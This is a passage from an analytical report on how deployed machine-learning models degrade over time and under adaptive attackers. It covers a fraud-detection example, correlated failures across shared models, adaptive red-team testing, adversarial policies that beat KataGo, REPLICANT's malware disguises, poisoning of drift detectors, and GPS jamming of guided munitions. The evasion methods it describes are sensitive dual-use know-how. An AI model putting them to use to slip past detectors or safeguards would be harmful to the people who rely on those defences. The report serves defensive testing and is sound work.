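An older version of this bound uses a distance twice as large. In *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) start from that version and show that half that distance is enough. They also call the older bound over-pessimistic, because it allows for the model's errors to lie exactly where the data has changed most.

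Under the bound, if the data changes by 0.05 in a month, the error rate can't rise by more than 5 percentage points that month. But the bank has to apply the bound to frauds separately. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the thieves could replace all their methods and reduce the catch rate to zero while moving the distribution of all payments by only 0.001.

But the bound doesn't show when the damage will come. In the margin illustration with a spread of 0.3, the distribution of margins moves by a total variation distance of about 0.60 every month, so the bound allows the error to rise by up to 60 points in any month. The error actually rises by almost nothing for four months, then by 5 points in the fifth month and 45 in each of the next two. By month 4, the distance from the original data is 0.999, practically its maximum, while the error is 0.04%. Anyone who tracked only that distance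 would see it approach its maximum before the model failed and barely change during the failure.

Total variation counts harmless and harmful changes alike. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from two outside hospitals differed greatly from the original hospital's, but the tumour classifier became much less accurate at only one of them. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a check for changes in a radio model's inputs flagged 43% of harmless stretches of data but only 13% of those where the model had become much worse.

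*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) shows that performance can fall unevenly when conditions shift steadily. The study simulated thirteen detectors of interference with satellite navigation, such as jamming and spoofing, and weakened the interference in four equal steps. It measured each detector's AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random case of interference above a random normal signal. Compared with the start, the average AUC was down 0.002 after the first step, 0.010 after the second, 0.019 after the third and 0.064 after the fourth, so about 70% of the total loss came in the last step.

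### Reliance on a few fragile features

Drebin scores an app by adding up a weight for each of its features, such as a permission it requests or a web address it contains, so researchers can trace which features pushed malware towards the boundary. Angioni and colleagues multiplied each feature's weight, *w*, by *m*, the monthly change in the share of malware with that feature. The product is the feature's contribution to the monthly change in malware's average score.

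Roughly 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decline. Some were signs of a harmless app that had become more common in malware. The address www.google.com, for example, had a weight of −0.44, and the share of malware containing it grew by 0.049 a month, which lowered the average score by 0.021 a month. Others were signs of malware, such as the old encryption method DES, that criminals were abandoning.

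The researchers then trained new versions of the detector with a cap on those 100 weights. Under the tighter of two caps, recall started below 70% and mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, but dropped to 36% near the end. The cap flattened the curve but lowered initial performance. The method works only for detectors that add up weights in this way.

A few fragile features can cause a large loss, but the loss will be abrupt only if they change together. Drebin's unstable features changed over many months. If Drebin had depended on one permission that the next version of Android abolished, its scores for new apps could have changed within weeks. The bank faces the same risk if its detector depends on a device identifier that a phone maker can withdraw.

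Combining several kinds of evidence helps limit the decline. In Baweja's simulation, learned detectors that used a single signal lost 0.033 of AUC on average, while those that used all five lost 0.013. This advantage could disappear if one event altered all five signals.

### Identical models failing together

The average detection rate across the forty banks using the vendor's detector fell gradually only because the fraud ring took twenty weeks to reach them all. If the ring had published its trick, other thieves could have used it against every bank on the same night, and the average would have fallen abruptly.

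*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) focuses on the probability that several models fail on the same case, which each model's average error rate doesn't measure. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.1% of good applicants. If they use the same model with the same information, all three reject 10%.

Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula for the variance of the average error of *N* models. If each model's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then:

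variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* term towards zero but does not change ρσ². If the models are identical, ρ is 1, so adding more does not reduce the variance.

To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They treated as error the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. A single model's error had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. Errors were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but not significantly more correlated between models from the same developer. A bank that buys a backup model from another supplier may therefore get less protection than it expects.

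Such estimates call for caution. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, and many models will fail on the same hard questions. In the trading experiment, sensible reactions to market momentum or analysts' views would also count as correlated errors. The 21 pairs came from only seven models.

Agreement isn't always harmful, either. When Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share of trading grew. The effect reversed when every model read the same false commentary claiming that the stock's displayed value was 25–30% too high. With that commentary and only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

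Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that reliance on a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. One objection they consider is that the same people may be excluded everywhere, which is a different concern from sudden failure. A single fix can also repair every copy of a shared model.

### Pass/fail thresholds downstream

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed how copies of the same system can overwhelm the people who support them. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during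 San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary on the site of Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others.

Waymo notes that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Systems with a fixed capacity typically work well until demand exceeds it. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute, 90 a minute cause little delay. If requests rise by a third, to 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute and reaches 1,200 after an hour, making the service unusable.

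A pass/fail outcome can turn a gradual change into a sudden one even without a queue. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested a simulated hopping robot under gradual drift. At one moderate drift intensity, the robot fell after an average of 25 steps, before any drift detector had raised an alarm. However, this robot fell about half the time even with almost no drift.

Long tasks create a similar threshold for AI agents. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90% of its tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 97% only 5%. A three-point drop in step accuracy could easily be mistaken for noise, but it would make this agent nearly useless. Real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) found a sharp boundary of this general kind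 in agents' success rates as they had more to keep track of, though it varied the tasks rather than the age of the model.

### Predicting degradation in advance

The bank would like to predict a failure from measurements it can make today. Baweja tried to predict how much AUC each navigation detector would lose, though not when, using only its scores from before the shift. Detectors with a high AUC but a small gap between attack scores and normal scores tended to lose the most. In simulation, the method explained 47% of the variation in losses among detectors not used to fit it (R² = 0.47). On recordings from a large field campaign, it explained 11%. For unfamiliar kinds of attack in those recordings, its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average loss.

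In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) measured feature stability with a score that rises when a feature that pointed to malware in the training data still does so in the next batch, and falls when it no longer does. The score's correlation with the detectors' F1 was 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in F1 on Android and half on Windows. Detectors with similar scores could still perform differently. Calculating the score also requires correct labels for the new batch, and a team that has those labels could measure the detector's performance directly.

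*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, October 2026) comes closest to a true early warning. Monin trained small image networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each training image had a coloured pixel in one corner that gave away the answer, so a network could learn to read the pixel instead of the digit and then do badly on images without it. Monin counted a network as degraded when its accuracy on images with and without the pixel differed by more than 5 points and the gap persisted.

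A simple statistical model, logistic regression, predicted whether this would happen within the next 200 training steps. Its inputs were nine measurements from the previous 100 steps, such as the network's confidence and how fast its parameters were changing, but not the results on clean images. It was right 74% of the time on new training runs, compared with 50% for a version whose only input was how long training had lasted. On networks that never degraded, it gave false warnings about 3% of the time.

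The signal partly depended on the type of network. Accuracy fell to 58% when Monin applied the same predictor to a multilayer perceptron, although a version that used only measures of confidence and uncertainty reached 65%. In the main test, half the moments came shortly before degradation and the rest came well before it. Failures would be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

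The more basic limitation for the bank is that Monin measured time in training steps. The networks got worse because they were still learning a bad habit while the data stayed the same, whereas a deployed detector has stopped learning and fails because the payments change. The study shows that a model's behaviour in training can reveal a hidden weakness before tests do, but it offers no way to predict the month a deployed model will fail.

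### A checklist for a given system

One route to sudden failure is enough to cause one, so the answers to these questions shouldn't be averaged into an overall score.

1. **What exactly is declining, and over what interval?** Choose between one device and the whole fleet, and between daily and monthly figures, before calling anything gradual.
2. **What could change for everyone at once?** List software releases, new rules, product launches and tricks that criminals could share as software. Estimate the share of inputs that each would affect in its first week.
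3. **How alike are the margins?** Plot them separately for each main type of input. If the average margin is μ, the spread is *s* and margins shrink by *v* a month, half of the inputs will have failed after μ/*v* months. The middle two-thirds of the loss will take about 2*s*/*v* months. In the illustration, that is four months with a spread of 1 and just over one month with a spread of 0.3.
4. **Which features could disappear together?** Remove the most important ones, singly and in groups that depend on the same supplier or technology, and test the model again. A large loss from one removal points to a possible abrupt failure.
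5. **Who else uses this model or a similar one?** Run the main model and its backup on the same difficult recent cases, and count how often both fail.
6. **What breaks when errors rise slightly?** Find out how many cases staff can review in a day, and work out the error rate at which they would fall behind.
7. **Can an opponent test the model repeatedly?** If so, plan for an abrupt failure even if the margins are wide and past declines were gradual.

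## Testing a model against opponents who adapt

Suppose the bank retrains its detector after the June attack, and the new version blocks 95% of the $30 pharmacy payments that used to get through. The bank has dealt with one trick, but this result gives little idea of how long the new version will keep working. The ring will look for a new trick that gets past it, and a test on old attacks doesn't include that search.

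Security researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed around the details of a particular defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) uses this definition and argues that robustness to a fixed set of attacks is a weak claim, because hundreds of papers already achieve it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found the same problem in language model safeguards, some of which look strong against fixed attacks but become much less reliable once attackers adapt.

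### How to run an adaptive test

1. Freeze the defence, including its thresholds and any rules around the model, so that everyone attacks the same version.
2. Let testers adapt to it. They should be able to try something, see the result and try again, as the fraud ring can.
3. Record how often they succeed and how much effort it took, in attempts, computing time or hours of work.
4. Patch the model against what they found.
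5. Test the patched version with the old attacks, to check the patch, and then with new attackers who adapt to it. Some of them should start from scratch, so that they don't all search near the old attack.

The bank can use the record of effort to estimate how long a patch will last. Suppose testers need 2,000 trial payments to find a trick that beats the patched detector, and a fraud ring can make 100 trial payments a day. The patch might then last about 20 days against that ring, or less if the ring is more skilful than the testers. If each new version takes more effort to beat than the one before, the defence is improving.

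Testers also have to adjust their methods to each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended agents and attacked each with 432 versions of one attack method that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A team that reuses the settings that beat last year's model may therefore conclude that this year's model is safe when the new model only resists those settings.

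### KataGo, patched and beaten again

The longest public record of this kind of test comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines. The December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits.

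*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The program played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's parameters.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

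So they trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

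In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to a model's training. They started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. But after the attacker trained further against the patched versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

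*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the experiment with two later versions. The table shows the attackers trained to beat each version. Training compute is in GPU-days (one V100 graphics chip running for one day) and excludes the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| KataGo version | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Added training (GPU-days) |
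|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | about 1,700 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attack's win rate dropped sharply when KataGo's search exceeded 1,024 visits.

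In February 2024, the developers added positions from both December attackers to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to 0%. But a retrained cyclic attacker then won 75% of games against the same version, so testing only on known attacks would have made the patch look more effective than it was.

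Tseng and colleagues think the drop from 1,098 to 293 GPU-days is more likely to reflect problems with the earlier attacker's training than KataGo becoming easier to beat. In their view, the earlier attacker probably trained on an inefficient schedule and happened to settle on a version of the attack that was hard to improve. A better method could have used less compute, so the figures in the last column are upper limits on the amount needed.

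A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. Testers who stopped early would have reported that KataGo was robust.

### Two other defences for Go

KataGo's developers had added attacks to its training as people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried doing this systematically, alternating between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The defenders quickly learned to beat the attacker they trained against more than 95% of the time at 256 visits.

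The final defender still lost 59% of games at 4,096 visits to an attacker trained against it, and 42% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The repeated training therefore made some attacks harder to carry out. It also made the final defender somewhat weaker in ordinary play, where it lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 version but remained superhuman.

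Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defenders took 282. Patching a known attack takes relatively little compute. Much more goes into finding enough different attacks for the model to learn the general idea, and Go programs seem to need many of them. Nearly all the successful attackers used some form of the cyclic attack. A human amateur who understood one form could defend against them all, but KataGo kept losing to new variations.

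The third defence changed the network itself. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which focuses on local patterns and so might struggle to judge a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals, but a retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Training the attacker took more than four times as much computing power as training the program it beat, counting the earlier attacker it started from. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions.

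A later design mixes the two kinds of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a mixed network with a purely convolutional one in 720 games against the original cyclic attacker. The games began from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. This is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo had done even better against old attackers shortly before new ones beat it.

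The pattern also appears outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in settings where several agents share an environment, a retrained defence collapsed when the attackers also retrained and used a different number of attacking agents.

### Keeping a malware detector current and robust

Go's rules don't change, so KataGo only has to deal with attackers, but a malware detector also has to keep up with new apps. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training for one problem helps with the other, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024 and seven kinds of detector.

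REPLICANT is a program that learns by trial and error to disguise malware. It chooses from a fixed list of changes that leave the malware working, and decides when to submit the result to a detector. In the main test it practised on a substitute detector, and the real target returned only a pass or fail result for each app. The main measure, attack success rate, was the share of malicious apps that got past the detector within 20 submissions. McFadden and colleagues counted only apps that every detector had caught in their original form.

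REPLICANT succeeded with 78.8% of these apps, averaging 7.4 submissions per app. APG, the best earlier attack designed for Android, succeeded with 65.2%, and the best of five attacks adapted from ones on Windows detectors succeeded with about 73%. These averages cover 1,764 pairings of a substitute and a target. In many pairings, the two models differed in design, the app features they used, or the year of their training data. When they differed only in which apps they were trained on, REPLICANT succeeded with 96.6%.

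The researchers then hardened the detectors through 15 rounds of adversarial training. The testers now had full access to the detectors:

| Attack used for hardening | Success rate of REPLICANT | Success rate of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

A team that hardened its detectors with APG and tested them only with APG would have greatly underestimated the risk. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to REPLICANT generating many different disguises while it was learning, whereas APG kept reusing a few.

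Even the better hardening depended on the attacker having no new options. In another experiment, the researchers hardened detectors using only half the list of changes. REPLICANT's success rate was 8.7% when limited to the same half, and 91.3% when it could use the whole list. A defence can therefore pass an adaptive test and still fail abruptly when opponents gain a new tool. Testers can check for this by reserving some attack methods for the final test.

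To study ageing, McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for three years. Some were updated monthly, each time using new labels for the 400 apps they had classified with the least certainty. The table shows the average F1 score over time (AUT, on a scale from 0 to 100) and REPLICANT's average success rate with full access.

| Treatment | F1 over three years | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
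| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates that include new attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 score but barely hindered the attacker. Hardening stopped the attacker, but it did little to slow the model's ageing and lowered the average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8. Hardening the model and then updating it recovered most of the F1 score, but the attack success rate rose to 19.4% because the monthly updates contained no disguised malware and gradually undid some of the hardening. The joint method, which runs a new round of attacks on each month's malware and adds the disguised versions to the update, kept almost all of the F1 gain from updating and the protection from hardening.

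The attackers in this table learned their methods at the start and didn't adapt as the detectors changed. Hardening held these fixed attackers to a 0.1% success rate, but attackers who trained directly against detectors with the same kind of hardening succeeded 9.9% of the time. The joint method's 0.6% could likewise be much higher against an opponent who adapts to every monthly update. The experiment still shows that ordinary updates can weaken a defence, so the bank should repeat its adaptive test after routine retraining as well as after a patch.

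Hardening can also have far greater drawbacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a Windows malware detector that regularly adapts to new malware using a small number of labels. Hardening it with disguised versions of recent malware reduced one attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1%, with little effect on ordinary detection. Adding disguised versions of older malware reduced the rate to 3.2%, but cut the detection of ordinary malware by 32–44% and required 76.8 times as much computation for training. Neither method protected the detector against a second kind of attack.

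Attackers can also target the updating process. Many teams use a separate program to detect drift and guide updates. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines how attackers can evade such a program or corrupt its training data. An adaptive test should therefore cover the whole system that keeps the model current.

### How realistic are laboratory attackers?

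Many researchers doubt that these tests resemble real attacks. Some laboratory attacks use a model's gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the model's score. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real intruders can't see the gradients of a deployed network-intrusion detector, and that outsiders usually can't query the detector. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade such a system. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar case but relies partly on work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent evidence.

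Results depend heavily on how much access the attacker has. In the Windows study, an attacker with full access to the undefended detector succeeded every time, while a more realistic one, who could see only the detector's scores, succeeded 13% of the time. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that a robust model may not be worthwhile where attacks are hard to mount or attackers could gain just as much from an easier crime.

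These are good reasons not to treat a 100% success rate in the laboratory as a forecast. But an attacker doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best. In its main test, REPLICANT got only pass-or-fail answers, which is about what the fraud ring gets when it submits a payment. The bank can therefore run its test once with this realistic level of access and once with full access to the model. The realistic test is the better guide to how long a patch will last, and the full-access test shows how badly the model could fail if it leaked.

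The computation needed to find an attack also matters less if others can copy it. The cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to find its strategy, but Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the KataGo research team, learned it by studying records of the attacker's games. Pelrine then used it without help from a computer and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Some of the later attacks were harder to reproduce. Pelrine reproduced the May 2024 attack on the third attempt, against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The December cyclic attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the gift attack worked only when KataGo had almost no search. Reusing an attack's general method also tends to work better than reusing its exact output. When McFadden and colleagues submitted malware that had fooled the substitute detector to the real target unchanged,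 43.3% evaded detection, compared with 78.8% when REPLICANT could keep adjusting it.

A lack of past attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. After they published the cyclic attack, other players used it to beat KataGo and several other leading Go programs.

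## Field evidence: guided weapons and deepfake detectors

A laboratory test can hold everything fixed except the attack. In the field, the opponent, the conditions, how people use the system and how they record results can all change in the same month, so a drop in performance has several possible explanations. The best-known example is a guided artillery shell in Ukraine, whose performance declined at very different speeds according to different published accounts.

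Excalibur is a 155 mm shell that steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. It tracks its motion with inertial sensors and corrects its position estimate with GPS. A jammer can drown out the weak satellite signals with noise, and a spoofer can replace them with false ones.

The shell is not a trained model, so it has no model age, and its degradation can only be plotted against the time since Russia began using a countermeasure. The comparison with a deployed model is still useful because both are fixed products facing an adaptive opponent.

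### Six weeks or seven months

In written testimony to a US House subcommittee in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that Excalibur had been 70% effective when first used in Ukraine and only 6% effective six weeks later (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). At the hearing itself, he said the same fall took "a matter of a few months" (House Armed Services Committee, *Too Critical to Fail*, 2024). He also wrote that a Ukrainian radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming, but at the hearing he said about three weeks. These durations are better read as rough impressions than as measurements.

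A footnote in the testimony credits Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence think tank. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) gives the same 70% and 6% but dates the 6% to August 2023. Ukraine received its first Excalibur shells in March 2022, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*. If the 70% describes shells fired that spring, the two figures are more than a year apart. The steepest part of the decline could still have taken six weeks, but Patt doesn't say when those weeks began.

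The other account comes from confidential Ukrainian military reports. The Washington Post obtained them and reported, in a story republished by the Sun Journal, that the success rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% over the next several months. The New York Times gave more detail, though its journalists saw only one report and had a second described to them, according to the version in The Japan Times (2024). According to Kyiv Post's summary of the figures, the data covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

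These figures are slightly inconsistent. The cost of each successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million over the same months. If the price of a shell stayed the same, the August hit rate would have been about 9%, not 6%. The difference is small compared with the overall fall, but it suggests that the journalists' sources did not all use the same calculation.

The Ukrainian account is the better guide to how fast the average fell, because it covers a known period, known fronts and a large number of shells. Only the January and August figures are public, so it is unclear how the average fell between those months. The figures are consistent with either a steady loss of seven points a month or a collapse in a single week.

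### How averaging can change the curve

Reports from the time suggest that the failures began abruptly in particular places. The Economist's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) describes weeks without a successful hit after a change in March 2023. The Kyiv Independent also writes that the shells "suddenly" started missing that month. But the jamming was patchy because Russia had too few jammers to cover everything. The large ones also gave away their positions, so Russia had to move many of its best ones back from the front. A crew within range of a jammer could therefore have had very different results from a crew fifty kilometres away on the same day.

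Suppose there are three fronts, and the hit rate on each falls overnight from 55% to 6% when a jammer arrives. The jammers arrive at the start of March, May and July. The table shows the average hit rate if every front keeps firing 100 shells a month, and if crews cut back to 10 once jammed.

| Months | Fronts jammed | Average if firing stays constant | Average if jammed crews cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
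| January–February | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| March–April | 1 | 39% | 53% |
| May–June | 2 | 22% | 47% |
| July–August | 3 | 6% | 6% |

When crews fire at a constant rate, the average falls by about 16 points every second month. The spread of jamming makes three abrupt failures look like a gradual decline, just as growing exposure did across the vendor's forty banks. When jammed crews fire less, the average barely moves until July and then drops by 41 points, so the same three local failures look like one late collapse.

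Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells later in the study, and many of those shots went unobserved. The assessment warned that this left the precise success rate unclear. Suppose crews fire 100 shells in August, and observers see 50 of them land, including 3 hits. The reported rate is 6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the unobserved shells hit, to 53%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the observed half could easily be unrepresentative, for example because drones could film only where jamming was weak.

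Sources also disagree about the cause of Excalibur's decline. Watling and Sylvia blame Russian electronic warfare, and the Ukrainian assessment blames GPS jamming in particular. The Economist thought it more likely that jammers were disrupting the radar fuze that sets off the shell. Kyiv Post adds that bad target coordinates or skipped preparation steps could have contributed, and that no one has published what counted as a hit. Other countries' guided shells also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS. In the summer of 2023, when the Ukrainian figures were near their lowest, a Western official told The Economist that Excalibur was hitting its targets again.

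A useful field record would list, for each week and front, how many guided shells crews fired, how many landings observers saw, and how many shells hit, using a fixed definition of a hit. It would also track the accuracy of the same crews' ordinary shells. If both types became less accurate at the same time, bad coordinates would be a likely cause, but if only the guided shells did, jamming would be more likely. The bank can similarly track each merchant type separately and count the payments nobody has investigated yet.

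### A patch that lasted about two months

The public record on the Excalibur shell ends with Ukraine giving up on it. The record on the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, also covers a fix and Russia's response to it. Ukraine first used JDAMs in February 2023, and success rates dropped within weeks, according to the Washington Post. Bombs missed by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems in May, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

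Losing the GPS signal does not seem enough to explain the largest misses. According to US Air Force figures quoted by Kyiv Post, half of JDAMs should land within 30 metres of the target even without GPS, if the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate starting position and the fall lasts no more than 100 seconds. The Economist, citing leaked documents, reports that part of the fix was to make sure the bomb had a good GPS signal before it left the plane. This is consistent with bombs having received inaccurate starting positions, though false GPS signals during the fall could also have caused such large errors.

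The JDAM hit rate was above 60% over much of the year. That average doesn't reflect the two declines or the patch between them, but it does show that a countermeasure can repeatedly reduce a system's accuracy without making it useless.

The same assessment gives a hit rate of nearly 90% for the GBU-39, a small guided bomb dropped from aircraft. Ukraine had received it only in November 2023, and the reports were finished by April 2024, so Russia had had less than six months to respond. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that were still effective to become much less so within a year. The bomb's high hit rate when dropped from aircraft was also poor evidence of how it would perform in other roles, since a ground-launched version performed badly, apparently in part because of jamming, tactics and logistics.

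Patt estimates that a new weapon stays at peak efficiency for about two weeks. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, also describes innovation cycles measured in weeks. In 2023, for instance, small attack drones mostly used two radio bands, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they had spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and defenders didn't have enough jammers to cover the whole range. The jammers went out of date because drone makers moved to frequencies they didn't reach.

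Patt also reports that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had about 50% efficiency, while units that depended on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20%. Faster updates probably explain some of that gap, but the comparison can't show how much, because units with their own programmers may also have better pilots and equipment.

### AI target recognition on drones

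Jamming has made machine learning more attractive to drone makers. If a drone can recognise a target and steer itself through the last part of its flight, it can hit the target even after losing contact with its pilot. Unlike Excalibur, such a drone depends on a trained model, which can go out of date.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 a Ukrainian team called Avengers trained models to spot Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. The models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely along most of those roads. The team switched to drone footage, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes. This was a distribution shift rather than a countermeasure, because Russia did not withdraw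 to defeat the models.

Decoys and camouflage are at least partly countermeasures against AI models, though the inflatable tanks and fake artillery that both armies use also fool human observers. Anti-drone nets are harder to classify because they change the outline the model has to recognise, but their main purpose may be to stop the drone physically. Avengers therefore built a separate validation set of tanks in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and covered by nets.

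CSIS describes frequent retraining on new battlefield data as the main response. The most specific timing it gives is for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft and drones by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training and then updates the sensors remotely, so the unreliable period lasts longer than that week.

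Access to data is therefore a large part of staying current. Avengers lets vetted developers train on selected footage inside a protected military system. A drone maker can ask for video that matches its drone's camera, resolution and flying height. In March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, extended this approach to companies from allied countries. The collection contains millions of videos, including some of targets trying to dodge, according to a New York Times report relayed by the trade site DroneXL. Companies can train models on the footage but can't keep copies.

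The archive likely has a gap because there may be no recording of what happens after a jammer cuts a drone's video link. The hardest conditions could therefore be the least represented. Developers could check for this by comparing the number of videos from each area with the number of drones launched there.

Fresh data doesn't guarantee good performance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Published footage showed Lancets striking some artillery and rocket launchers but didn't show them pursuing camouflaged targets. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested similar technology for almost two years still called it "raw" and said the cameras on small attack drones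 couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

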